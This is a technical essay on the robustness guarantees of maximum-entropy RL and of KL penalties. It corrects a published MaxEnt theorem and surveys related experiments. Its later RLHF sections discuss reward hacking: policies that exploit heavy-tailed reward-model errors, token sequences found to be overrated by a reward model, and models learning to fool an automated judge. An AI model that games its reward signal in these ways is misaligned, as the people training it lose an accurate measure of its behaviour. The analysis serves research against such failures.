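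## Does maximum-entropy RL protect against changed dynamics?

The exact penalties for uncertain transitions all contain the value function, but an entropy bonus does not. MaxEnt RL still has a reputation for coping with changed dynamics, and papers that mention this usually cite Eysenbach and Levine (2021). According to Theorem 4.2 of that paper, MaxEnt RL maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of transition kernels, not the worst-case return itself. The checks below, which are not in the paper, show that even the lower bound needs a correction.

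### The claim

Episodes last $T$ steps without discounting, and the temperature is 1. Every reward must be positive, and the next state must have finite entropy. The agent doesn't train on the reward $r$ that it is supposed to collect robustly. It trains on a "pessimistic" reward,

$$\bar r(s,a)=\tfrac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H[s'\,|\,s,a].$$

The second term is the entropy of the next state under the nominal dynamics, so the agent gets a bonus for going where the outcome is hard to predict. Computing it requires a model of the dynamics. If every state is equally noisy, the term is constant and the agent can ignore it.

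The adversary replaces the nominal kernel $P_0$ with some $\tilde P$. On average over the agent's nominal trajectories, the replacement must satisfy

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_{a',s'}\frac{P_0(s'|s_t,a')}{\tilde P(s'|s_t,a')}\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The left side is large when a transition that was common in training becomes rare. The inner sum covers every action in the state, including those the agent hardly uses. Theorem 4.2 states that for some $\varepsilon$, every $\tilde P$ in this set satisfies

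$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;\tilde P,r)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P_0,\bar r)+\log T\big).$$

A corollary gives the same bound with the ordinary expected return on the left.

Training on $\bar r$ differs from the usual practice of adding a small entropy bonus to the task reward. Multiplying the objective by $T$ gives $\log r$ a weight of 1 and the policy's entropy a weight, or temperature, of $T$, which is very high for a long episode. If the dynamics are deterministic, the best policy follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the geometric mean of its rewards. A route with rewards twice as high is therefore only twice as likely, and an agent with many mediocre routes will rarely take the best one.

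### From changed dynamics to changed rewards

The first half of the proof is sound. It uses importance weighting to rewrite the return under $\tilde P$ as an average over nominal trajectories, with each trajectory weighted by its probability under $\tilde P$ divided by its probability under the nominal kernel. The policy cancels from the weights because it is the same under both kernels.

The proof then uses Jensen's inequality twice. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, first across trajectories and then across the $T$ steps of an episode. This gives

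$$\log\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\ge\log T+\mathbb E_{P_0}\Big[\tfrac1T\sum_t\log r_t\Big]-\mathbb E_{P_0}\Big[\sum_t\log\frac{P_0(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{\tilde P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

The last term acts as a reduction in the reward at each step, so the earlier result on adversarial rewards applies. This term is also the KL divergence between the two kernels, summed along the trajectory.

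Both uses of Jensen's inequality can make the bound very loose. If an episode has two steps with rewards 1 and 0.01, the return is 1.01, but the bound is 0.2 even when the dynamics don't change. Tasks with sparse rewards therefore get very weak guarantees. Adding a constant to every reward tightens the bound but shrinks the differences in $\log r$, so the trained policy becomes more random.

The inequality so far contains no policy entropy. If the adversary were limited to a KL ball around each state-action pair, the best policy for this bound would maximize the average of $\log r$. Entropy enters only because the adversary's budget is a sum over all actions in a state.

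### The missing budget

In the second half of the proof, the adversary chooses the log ratios $\Delta(s,a,s')=\log(P_0/\tilde P)$ to do as much damage as its budget allows. As in the proof for rewards, a penalty of weight 1 replaces the budget, and conjugation turns the penalty into an entropy. Here it is the joint entropy of the action and the next state, which is the sum of the policy's entropy and the dynamics entropy in $\bar r$.

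The proof also repeats the omission in Theorem 4.1, where the budget $\varepsilon$ was never subtracted from the guarantee. Here the guarantee is exponential, so the correction shrinks it by a factor:

$$\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\;\ge\;e^{-\varepsilon}\,\exp\big(J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi;P_0,\bar r)+\log T\big).$$

A simple example shows that the correction is necessary. Suppose there are two states and two actions, every action leads to each state with probability 1/2, and the reward is always 1. The agent chooses each action with probability 1/2. In a one-step episode its return is 1, or 1.693 with the entropy bonus, whatever the dynamics are. The pessimistic objective is $0+0.693+0.693=1.386$, so the printed theorem gives a lower bound of $e^{1.386}=4$. Over ten steps the bound is about 10 million, while the true MaxEnt return is 16.9.

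The set contains the unchanged dynamics if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.386 per step and is empty for any smaller value. The printed inequality therefore holds in this example only when the set is empty. With the factor $e^{-\varepsilon}$, the guarantee at $\varepsilon=1.386$ is exactly 1.

A constant reward also rules out an equality. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers all penalties that depend only on the policy and the nominal kernel. When the reward is the same everywhere, changing the kernel doesn't affect the return, so a penalty equal to the worst-case loss must be zero. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for every other reward too. Entropy of any kind therefore can't exactly solve a robust problem with uncertain transitions, which agrees with the exact penalties found by Derman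 and colleagues.

Ashlag and colleagues also derive their own lower bound, for a penalty on the entropy of the states an agent visits, and they keep the $-\varepsilon$ term. In their derivation, adding policy entropy to the objective loosens the bound without changing the adversary's set. They don't claim the bound is tight, and they note that policy entropy often helps in their experiments.

### Are the training dynamics in the set?

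Even when the dynamics are unchanged, the divergence that defines the set is not zero. Every ratio is 1, so the sum equals the number of possible combinations of action and next state, and its logarithm is $\log 4$ per step in the example above. The set therefore includes the training dynamics only if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

A tiny $\varepsilon$ would make the theorem vacuous, so Eysenbach and Levine address its size in Lemma 4.3. They state that $\varepsilon$ is the expected total, over the episode, of the policy's entropy and the entropy of the adversary's next states, and is therefore at least the policy's total entropy. They conclude that the set is not trivial and that a larger entropy coefficient makes it larger.

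The bound doesn't support the first conclusion. For each action, the ratios $P_0/\tilde P$ sum to at least 1 over the next states, so with $n$ actions every kernel has a divergence of at least $\log n$ per step. The policy's entropy is at most $\log n$, so knowing that $\varepsilon$ is at least the entropy doesn't show that the set contains any kernel, unless the policy is uniform and the dynamics are deterministic.

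The exact formula does a little better. In the fair-coin example, it gives $\varepsilon=0.693+0.693=1.386$ per step, and the set contains only the training dynamics. If the agent instead chooses its actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the adversary's next states are still equally likely, the formula gives $0.325+0.693=1.018$. No kernel has a divergence that low, so the set is empty.

The formula is wrong because of an error in the proof's normalization step. The adversary's probabilities must sum to 1 for each action, and according to the proof, adding a suitable term $c(s,a)$ to $\Delta$ ensures this without changing the objective. But $c$ depends on the action, and the logarithm contains a sum over all actions, so $c$ doesn't cancel. The error doesn't invalidate the lower bound, because ignoring the constraint only gives the adversary more options. It does affect the lemma, which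 computes $\varepsilon$ from the resulting $\Delta$. If each action has the same number of possible next states, that $\Delta$ describes a valid transition kernel only when the policy is uniform.

The correction also weakens the second conclusion, that more entropy gives more robustness. Substituting the lemma's $\varepsilon$ into the corrected bound cancels the policy's entropy exactly and leaves the KL bound from the first half of the proof. The guarantee therefore no longer grows with the entropy, although the set does.

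Eysenbach and Levine's worked example has the same difficulty. States and actions lie between −10 and 10, and the next state is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt2$ and shifts the mean by $\beta$. Recomputing the integral gives a divergence of

$$\tfrac12\beta^2+\tfrac12\log(8\pi)+\log 20=\tfrac12\beta^2+4.61$$

per step. (Their constant is larger by 1.04, apparently through an arithmetic slip.) The unchanged dynamics have a divergence of $\log 400=5.99$ if the next state stays within its range, and an infinite one if the normal distribution has its full tails. By this measure, a kernel with extra noise and a mean shifted by 1.6 is closer to the training dynamics than the training dynamics are to themselves. Eysenbach and Levine do remark that an adversary who keeps the original variance would incur an infinite penalty.

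Replacing the sum over actions and next states with an average removes the problem. The state-entropy bound of Ashlag and colleagues uses an average, so unchanged dynamics have a divergence of zero. With the same change, the policy-entropy bound is still loose over long episodes. For deterministic dynamics, 100 steps and a policy whose entropy is 0.1 below the maximum at each step, its guarantee for unchanged dynamics is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times lower than the guarantee from the KL bound.

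### A choice that entropy makes worse

The corrected theorem still says something about which changes MaxEnt RL can withstand. Suppose an agent chooses once. Option X is a single action that pays 1. Option Y consists of eight equivalent actions that each pay 0.9. At $\tau=1$, MaxEnt RL takes one of the Y actions with probability

$$\frac{8e^{0.9}}{e+8e^{0.9}}=0.88,$$

and its expected return is 0.91. If Y then starts to fail half the time, the return drops to 0.52, while an agent that always chose X would still receive 1.

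This doesn't contradict the corrected theorem. Suppose every action succeeds with certainty in training, and the adversary lowers the success probabilities to $q_a$. With one step, the pessimistic reward is $\log r$, and the resulting policy also picks Y with probability 0.88. The divergence is $\log\sum_a 1/q_a$, which equals $\log 17$ when the adversary halves the success rate of all eight Y actions. The guarantee for that budget is $8.2/17=0.48$, below the actual 0.52.

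With the same budget, the adversary could leave Y unchanged and cut the success rate of X to 1/9, so an agent that always chooses X guarantees only 0.11 against this set. The MaxEnt agent here chooses each action in proportion to its reward, which is the best policy against this adversary, and the bound of 0.48 is exact.

In practice, the protection depends on whether the adversary resembles the changes one expects. The uncertainty set suits failures that affect one action at a time, because the rest of the eight alternatives still work. It is unsuitable if one cause disables all eight, as when they are eight ways of gripping the same slippery object. An entropy bonus reflects how many actions the policy spreads over, but not whether those actions fail together.

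Now suppose that either X or Y, but not both, may fail half the time. Always choosing X guarantees 0.5 and the MaxEnt policy guarantees 0.52, so entropy barely helps. The best policy chooses X with probability 0.47 and guarantees 0.71. A KL penalty with a reference policy that gives X and Y equal weight comes close, with 0.69. The MaxEnt policy falls short mostly because it treats eight versions of Y as separate options.

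Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any temperature and any amount, there is an MDP in which the entropy-regularized policy's CVaR is lower than the ordinary optimal policy's by that amount. In their construction, a safe route pays a fixed reward, and a risky one has almost the same mean but a disastrous tail. The ordinary agent takes the safe route, while the entropy-regularized agent takes the risky one about half the time.

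### Eysenbach and Levine's experiments

In addition to the theorem, the original paper provides evidence from tests of trained agents on several simulated robots. Its MaxEnt agent is soft actor-critic (SAC).

| Task | Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping robots | Different body masses | MaxEnt RL with a large entropy coefficient did at least as well overall as two purpose-built robust methods |
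| Pushing a puck to a goal | New obstacle made of three 3 cm blocks | MaxEnt RL often went around it, and standard RL almost always hit it |
| Pushing a puck to a goal | Puck displaced in a random direction after 20 steps | Only the largest entropy coefficient withstood the larger displacements |
| Pressing a button | Button appears closer or further away | MaxEnt RL was more robust |
| Inserting a peg in a hole | Hole moved to the worst position a search could find | Both methods succeeded nearly always for small shifts, only MaxEnt RL at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither beyond that |

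The two robust methods in the first row, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, train the agent against a second player that interferes with its actions. They build on an older algorithm than SAC, which could explain part of the difference. To test this, Eysenbach and Levine gave the robust methods larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. These changes made little difference, except that PR-MDP with a larger network performed best on the hopping robot when the robot's mass was high. Each result averages 30 episodes, with five random seeds.

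The appendix describes a cleaner comparison for the obstacle test, in which both agents ran on the same code over 100 episodes, with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for MaxEnt RL and 0.00001 for standard RL. The displaced-puck test is the most informative about the effect of entropy because it varies only the coefficient. All the agents performed well without the disturbance, and their performance differed only when the dynamics changed.

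Another experiment shows that MaxEnt RL does more than add noise. In a navigation task, the agent had to pass close to penalized regions at the start and had more room later. The MaxEnt policy was nearly deterministic in the first part and random in the second, and it often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. A standard policy with added random noise also got around the obstacle sometimes, but only by entering the penalized regions.

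These results support the claim that MaxEnt RL can be robust, but they don't test Theorem 4.2. Most of these tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with deterministic dynamics. A deterministic next state in a continuous space has an entropy of minus infinity, which violates a premise of the theorem. A heavier body or a new obstacle also makes the original next state impossible, so the divergence is infinite and exceeds any finite $\varepsilon$.

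The agents' rewards also differ from those in the theorem. The appendix mentions no log transformation or dynamics entropy, and the standard reward in the pushing task is a sum of negative costs, so its logarithm is undefined. Eysenbach and Levine say that the pessimistic reward is hard to compute in general and that the relation between their set and the more usual KL sets is unknown. The experiments are better evidence for their informal explanation than for the theorem. They explain that a policy that has learned several ways to do a task still has some left when one stops working.

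### Later tests

If that explanation is right, policy entropy will fail when the agent's alternatives are all small variations on one route. Ashlag and colleagues tested this in a grid world, where agents trained on an empty grid and then faced one of three changes. They compared no regularization, policy entropy alone, and state entropy plus some policy entropy. In each case they used the largest coefficient that reduced the original performance by less than 5%, and ran 25 random seeds.

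When large walls blocked part of the grid, the agent with state entropy did much better than the other two. When small obstacles were scattered evenly, both kinds of entropy helped, policy entropy slightly more. Both also helped when the goal moved, but state entropy helped more. State entropy again did much better in a pushing task with a wall between the puck and the goal, a setup that closely resembles the 2021 obstacle test. The two results are compatible because Ashlag and colleagues compared kinds of entropy, while the earlier test compared entropy with almost none. The 5% limit may also have kept the coefficient lower than robustness required.

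But state entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy, and its advantage was no longer clear with only four trajectories per estimate. An agent that maximizes entropy on a single trajectory has an incentive to take one long, deterministic route, because it visits more states that way.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found the clearest benefit from raising the temperature. They studied whether an agent avoids failure states when its actions become noisy, rather than whether it keeps a high return. They argue that a safe policy can have high entropy only where many actions are safe, so an agent rewarded for present and future entropy avoids states with few safe actions. In a grid with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the most likely path further from the edge.

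SAC agents were then trained without noise on a pendulum and a hopping robot, with penalties for failure, and tested with random noise added to their actions. Over 100 episodes per temperature, agents trained at higher temperatures avoided failure under stronger noise. The tests used the policy's most likely action, so the benefit came from the states the agents had learned to visit, not from randomness in the policy at test time.

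This protection reduced task performance. The pendulum was supposed to lean towards 40 degrees, but it stayed closer to upright as the temperature rose. The hopping robot moved more slowly, and some agents learned to stand still. The protection also depended on the penalty for failure. For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the agent less safe, because the entropy it can collect outweighs the penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the most likely action safe, but their evidence for robustness to noise is experimental.

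More entropy does not always improve robustness, even without such penalties. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured how much performance two chaotic systems lost under noise. On the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, robustness improved as the entropy coefficient rose. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flows, it improved up to an intermediate coefficient and then got worse.

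The strongest negative evidence concerns performance on the training dynamics. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, construct a problem in which the agent chooses a number between −1 and 1, twice. A negative first choice leads to a good state, where a second choice between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other loses 20. Any other first choice leads to a bad state, where the agent loses 1 whatever it chooses.

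The agent should go to the good state, but at $\tau=1$ the entropy of a free choice in the bad state outweighs the difference in reward. Ignoring the discount factor of 0.99, the bad state is worth $-1+\log2=-0.31$ and the good one about $1+\log0.2=-0.61$. The best MaxEnt policy therefore goes to the bad state 58% of the time. In their experiment, SAC converged to the bad side, while PPO, a common algorithm that doesn't maximize entropy in this way, found the good one. This is the same problem as with X and Y, except that a range of actions replaces the eight copies.

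More generally, for continuous actions, inserting suitable intermediate states into any MDP can provably make the best MaxEnt policy match the worst policy of the original problem, while the original best policy keeps its value. Better exploration or more training would not help, because the MaxEnt objective itself has the wrong optimum.

In simulations with five random seeds, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including the standard hopping robot. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor under simplified dynamics but failed under realistic ones. The two algorithms differ in more than entropy, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of SAC that ignores the entropy bonus wherever it distorts the action values too much. This version did better on the vehicle and the quadrotor, which suggests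 that entropy caused much of the trouble. None of these tests changes the dynamics after training, but robustness to such changes is of little use if the agent already fails under the dynamics it trained on.

Recent robust methods often keep the entropy bonus and add separate protection against changed dynamics. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) credits the bonus with better exploration and robustness but uses SAC only as the base of an adversarial method. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) trains against four explicit families of transition uncertainty and aims to guarantee the final policy's worst-case return without the entropy bonus.

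## What the equivalences allow in practice, and what they do not

When an equivalence is exact, an agent can plan against an adversary without simulating one. Derman and colleagues measured the time this saves, starting with the 5×5 grid on which R² evaluation matched a direct robust solver.

### Faster planning and learning

On the grid, the agent starts in a random cell, and the episode ends when it reaches a cell with a reward of 1 or 10. Evaluating a uniformly random policy took 0.02 seconds with the R² penalty and 54.8 seconds with the robust solver, which runs a minimization at every iteration. The gap was even larger for modified policy iteration, which alternates between improving a policy and partly evaluating it.

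The 2023 version of the paper extends the approach to agents that learn from experience. Q-learning moves its estimate for each action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, and R² q-learning subtracts $\rho_r+\gamma\rho_P\|v\|$ from that target. Computing the norm adds at most a number of operations proportional to the number of states, whereas the robust version must solve a linear program. For (s,a)-rectangular balls, R² q-learning provably converges to the optimal robust values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

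| Computation | Ordinary | R² | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a fixed policy, 5×5 grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Find the best policy, one evaluation step per round | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| Find the best policy, four evaluation steps per round | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |
| One q-learning update, 10×10 grid | 0.0012 ms | 0.0077 ms | 30 ms |
| One double DQN update, Cartpole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

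In the 10×10 grid task, a rover looks for a short path to a goal and loses reward if it hits a rock. Ordinary and R² q-learning reached the highest reward within 4 seconds, while robust q-learning took more than two minutes. All three needed about the same number of iterations.

Double DQN replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Derman and colleagues trained the ordinary, robust and R² versions on three standard control tasks: Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and Mountaincar (driving a weak car up a hill). The R² update was only about nine times faster than the robust one, because training the network takes time in every version. The much larger speedups on the grids also depend on which robust algorithm is the baseline, because for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls, specialized robust algorithms need only a logarithmic factor more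 time than an ordinary update.

The trained agents were tested with physical properties such as gravity or mass changed, either from the start or abruptly at step 20. Over five seeds, the R² agent did about as well as the robust one, and both usually held up better than the ordinary agent. In Mountaincar, the R² agent was much less sensitive to gravity than the other two. In Cartpole, the three agents performed alike when the pole's mass changed.

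The theory doesn't explain these gains. Both radii were 0.0001 for every state and action, so the R² penalty only lowers the reward at each step. In all three tasks the reward is the same at every step until the episode ends, so the penalty doesn't change which policy is best (in Cartpole, as long as it stays below 1). The measured differences must come from the training process, perhaps from the smaller value estimates. The theory doesn't explain the rover results either, because the agents trained with perfectly reliable moves, and the shortest safe route is then best with or without a penalty per step.

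In the deep version, the effect of the radius also depends on the batch size. A continuous task has infinitely many states, so the algorithm estimates $\|v\|$ by taking the square root of the sum of squared values over a random batch. Doubling the batch size raises the penalty by about 41% at the same radius.

### Choosing a penalty from a set of errors

A designer who has some idea of the likely reward errors can derive the penalty from them. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 0.8, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.1, and the adversary may choose any errors $z$ with $(z_1/0.4)^2+(z_2/0.1)^2\le1$. The support function of this ellipse gives the penalty

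$$\sqrt{0.4^2\,\pi(a_1)^2+0.1^2\,\pi(a_2)^2}.$$

The best policy is $(0.19, 0.81)$, which guarantees 0.727. With an entropy penalty, the policy would favor the first action at every temperature, because the penalty does not depend on which estimate is more reliable.

Jiralerspong and colleagues apply the reward set to agents that build proteins or DNA sequences piece by piece. A trained network scores each finished object, but the object's true quality is known only after a laboratory test. They divide the gap between score and true quality into errors made at each construction step, which gives an s-rectangular set and therefore a penalty in each state. They first chose the penalty to improve the search, then worked out its reward set, which they used mainly to argue against the pure entropy bonus.

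The experiments compare several values of $\kappa$, the weight that shifts the regularizer from an entropy bonus ($\kappa=0$) to a KL penalty ($\kappa=1$). On a DNA task with only 65,536 possible sequences, where the best policy could be computed exactly, the method put much more probability on high-reward sequences than a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which samples objects in proportion to the exponential of their reward. On a task with $2^{120}$ possible bit strings, the method found strings much closer to the hidden targets when $\kappa$ was positive.

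The three larger tasks used real data on untranslated regions of messenger RNA, antimicrobial peptides, and variants of a 237-amino-acid fluorescent protein. Each method generated 100,000 training samples and was scored by the average reward of its best candidates that were sufficiently different from one another. Their method matched or beat the GFlowNet, PPO and SAC on all three tasks. On the fluorescent protein, PPO scored 0.66, the GFlowNet scored 1.90, and their method scored 2.44, 2.95, 2.66, 2.34 and 2.05 at $\kappa=0$, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

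The best value was therefore 0.25, and the worst was 1, the only value for which the set contains the proxy reward. Scores on the three larger tasks also came from the same network that supplied the training reward, so they can't show whether the penalty protects against the network's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues say that the duality between robustness and regularization no longer applies to their correlated proxies. Their claim holds for penalties on each state's action probabilities, but not for their own penalty on visits.

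### Reading a guarantee off a trained policy

The third use requires no change to training. For any policy $\pi$, reference policy $\pi_0$ and temperature $\tau$, the penalized return is a lower bound on the policy's return under every reward function in the KL set, as Brekelmans and colleagues point out. One can estimate it by running the policy in the nominal environment and averaging the reward minus $\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$.

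The temperature in this calculation need not be the one used in training. The same policy has a guarantee for each temperature. At higher temperatures, the guarantee covers a larger set of reward functions, but the guaranteed return is lower.

The set can also grow in another way. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses entropy and KL sets with a stated size $\varepsilon$, and in the KL case the worst-case loss is the usual penalty plus $\varepsilon$. Jiralerspong and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any convex penalty in a single state. For the KL penalty, the enlarged budget is

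$$\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\Delta r(s,a)/\tau}\le e^{\varepsilon/\tau}.$$

This is the original set with every reward allowed to fall by a further $\varepsilon$. It covers errors that lower all rewards together, which the original set leaves out.

### Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a pretrained language model and fits a reward model to human judgements of responses. It then trains the language model to maximize the learned reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model, which is the reference policy. Adding a token to a text is a deterministic transition, and the KL terms add up over the tokens, so we can treat a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action.

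The adversary's cut $\Delta r$ is then the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. The KL limit on a single cut, $\tau\log\frac{1}{\pi_0}$, is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ at $\tau=1$ for a response with reference probability 0.001. The adversary can approach this limit only by raising all other rewards without bound, but if it raises them by 0.1, it can still cut the rare response by 4.6. A KL penalty therefore offers substantial protection against a reward model that badly overrates one rare response and slightly underrates the rest.

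The protection is much weaker for errors that affect common responses. If the reward model overrates every response of some kind by the same amount, the limit depends on the total probability of that kind. The limit is 2.3 if the original model produces that kind 10% of the time, and 0.69 if it produces it half the time. Overrating long responses could be such an error. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that response length accounts for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF.

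Suppose a kind of response with reference probability 0.001 has a learned reward of 10, and all other responses have 0. At $\tau=1$, the best policy produces that kind 96% of the time. Its average learned reward is 9.57, and its guaranteed reward is 3.14. If these responses have a true reward of 0, the reward model's error is 10, which exceeds the limit of 6.9. The true reward is then outside the set that the guarantee covers, and the policy receives 0.

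Even when the true reward is inside the set, the guarantee only bounds the reward the fine-tuned model earns, so that model can still do worse than the original. Suppose the rare kind of response is really worth 3.1 and all others are worth 4.86, which the budget allows. The fine-tuned model then earns 3.18, above its guarantee of 3.14, but the original model would have earned 4.86.

Regret, the shortfall compared with the best response, is a more natural quantity to bound for this purpose. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) minimizes the worst-case regret for each prompt when the reward errors lie in an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\delta$. Dual norms solve the adversary's problem here too, and the worst-case regret is

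$$\max_i\big[\hat r_i+\delta\,\|e_i-\pi\|_*\big]-\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle,$$

where $\hat r$ lists the learned rewards and $e_i$ is the policy that always gives response $i$. With learned rewards $(1, 0.8)$ and an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 0.5, the best policy is $(0.7, 0.3)$, whose regret is at most 0.21. Maximizing the worst-case reward over the same ball gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, whose regret can reach 0.35.

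### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely. It models the learned reward as true utility plus an error. Suppose the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the original model's responses, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Then some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the original model in the limit.

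The construction makes extremely overrated responses slightly more common. Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the original model. A policy that produces rewards above one million once in a million responses raises the average by at least 1, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.00003. If the reward instead follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a policy can gain the same amount by producing rewards above 10 a tenth of the time, but its KL divergence is 5.0.

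This result is consistent with the equivalence between the KL penalty and the KL reward set. The true reward is in the enlarged set only if the average of $e^{X/\tau}$ over the original model's responses is at most $e^{\varepsilon/\tau}$. If the error $X$ is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite at every temperature, so the true reward is outside the set for every choice of $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$.

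For light-tailed errors, a suitable set does exist. If the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the original model, the required $\varepsilon$ is $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$. Choosing the temperature that gives the best guarantee leads to

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\text{true}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi[\text{learned}]-\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

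Kwa and colleagues also state a positive result: if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is unbounded, then utility under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The last step of their printed proof assumes its conclusion, but the result can be proved directly. The best policy multiplies the original probabilities by $e^{X/\tau}$ and $e^{\text{utility}/\tau}$. Because the error $X$ is independent of utility, the policy favours high utility exactly as much as it would without the error. This argument requires a best policy to exist at every temperature, which rules out errors with exponential tails.

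To see which case applies in practice, they used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that one of the reward models would overrate. The best sequence scored about 1.9 above the average text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35, so the KL penalty works very well against gibberish of this kind.

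Kwa and colleagues note that their search covered a tiny part of the space of sequences, and that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. They add that the policies behind the failure result are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may not find them. They consider poor outcomes more likely if designers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hit a target, as some RLHF systems do.

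### Other protections against reward errors

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on responses that become much more common. At order 2, it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. In the one-in-a-million example, the KL divergence was 0.00003, but the order-2 Rényi divergence is 13.8. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the reward increase for a family of heavy-tailed distributions. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token-level attacks, higher orders reduced reward inflation and kept the learned reward closer to a more trusted "gold" reward than a KL penalty did.

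The Rényi penalty is not convex in the policy, so no fixed set of rewards corresponds to it. But limiting the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the same as limiting $\chi^2$, and the $\chi^2$ penalty does correspond to a fixed set of rewards. With the penalty $\frac\tau2\chi^2$ at $\tau=1$, the adversary can cut the reward of a response with reference probability 0.001 by up to 499.5, compared with 6.9 under KL.

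Another option is to bound the reward, since a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* describes a method in which the training reward is the estimated probability that people would prefer a response to a reference response. Kwa and colleagues also recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards, but warn that such rewards can distort the objective when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

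A KL penalty on the policy also does not account for uncertainty in the reward model's estimate for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a probability distribution over each response's reward and lets an adversary change that distribution, with a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. This is the penalized adversary of risk-sensitive control, applied to rewards. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the worst-case reward is $m-s^2/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=1$, this is 0.5 below the mean when $s=1$, but only 0.005 below it when $s=0.1$. The paper sets this $\beta$ equal to the weight on the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, but notes that the two have different roles.

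The policy penalty may be redundant if the reward model is already pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the reward model was ordinary, but didn't need the penalty after the reward model was fine-tuned to be pessimistic. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards flat regions of the objective, where its analysis predicts that the reward model is more accurate. It reports better results than a KL penalty in several experiments with language models, including fewer cases in which the model learned to fool an automated judge. Both results are consistent with the equivalence, but they suggest that the KL set poorly describes the errors that real reward models make.

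### What the theorems don't license

Many training schemes lower the temperature over time, and the guarantee from an early, high temperature doesn't carry over to the final policy. In the earlier example with rewards $(2,1)$ and a uniform reference, the best policy at $\tau=1$ guarantees an expected reward of 1.620 against the $\tau=1$ set. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the policy almost deterministic, and its guarantee against the same set falls to 1.307. It guarantees 1.931 against the $\tau=0.1$ set, but that set allows no reward cut larger than 0.069. The same problem arises when a model behaves less randomly in use than in training, for example because it always picks the most likely token, so the guarantee has to be computed for the policy in use.

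A valid guarantee can also be too low to be useful. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\tau=0.1$, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 has a guarantee of at most 0, which any policy satisfies. Long responses make this more likely because the divergence adds up over tokens.

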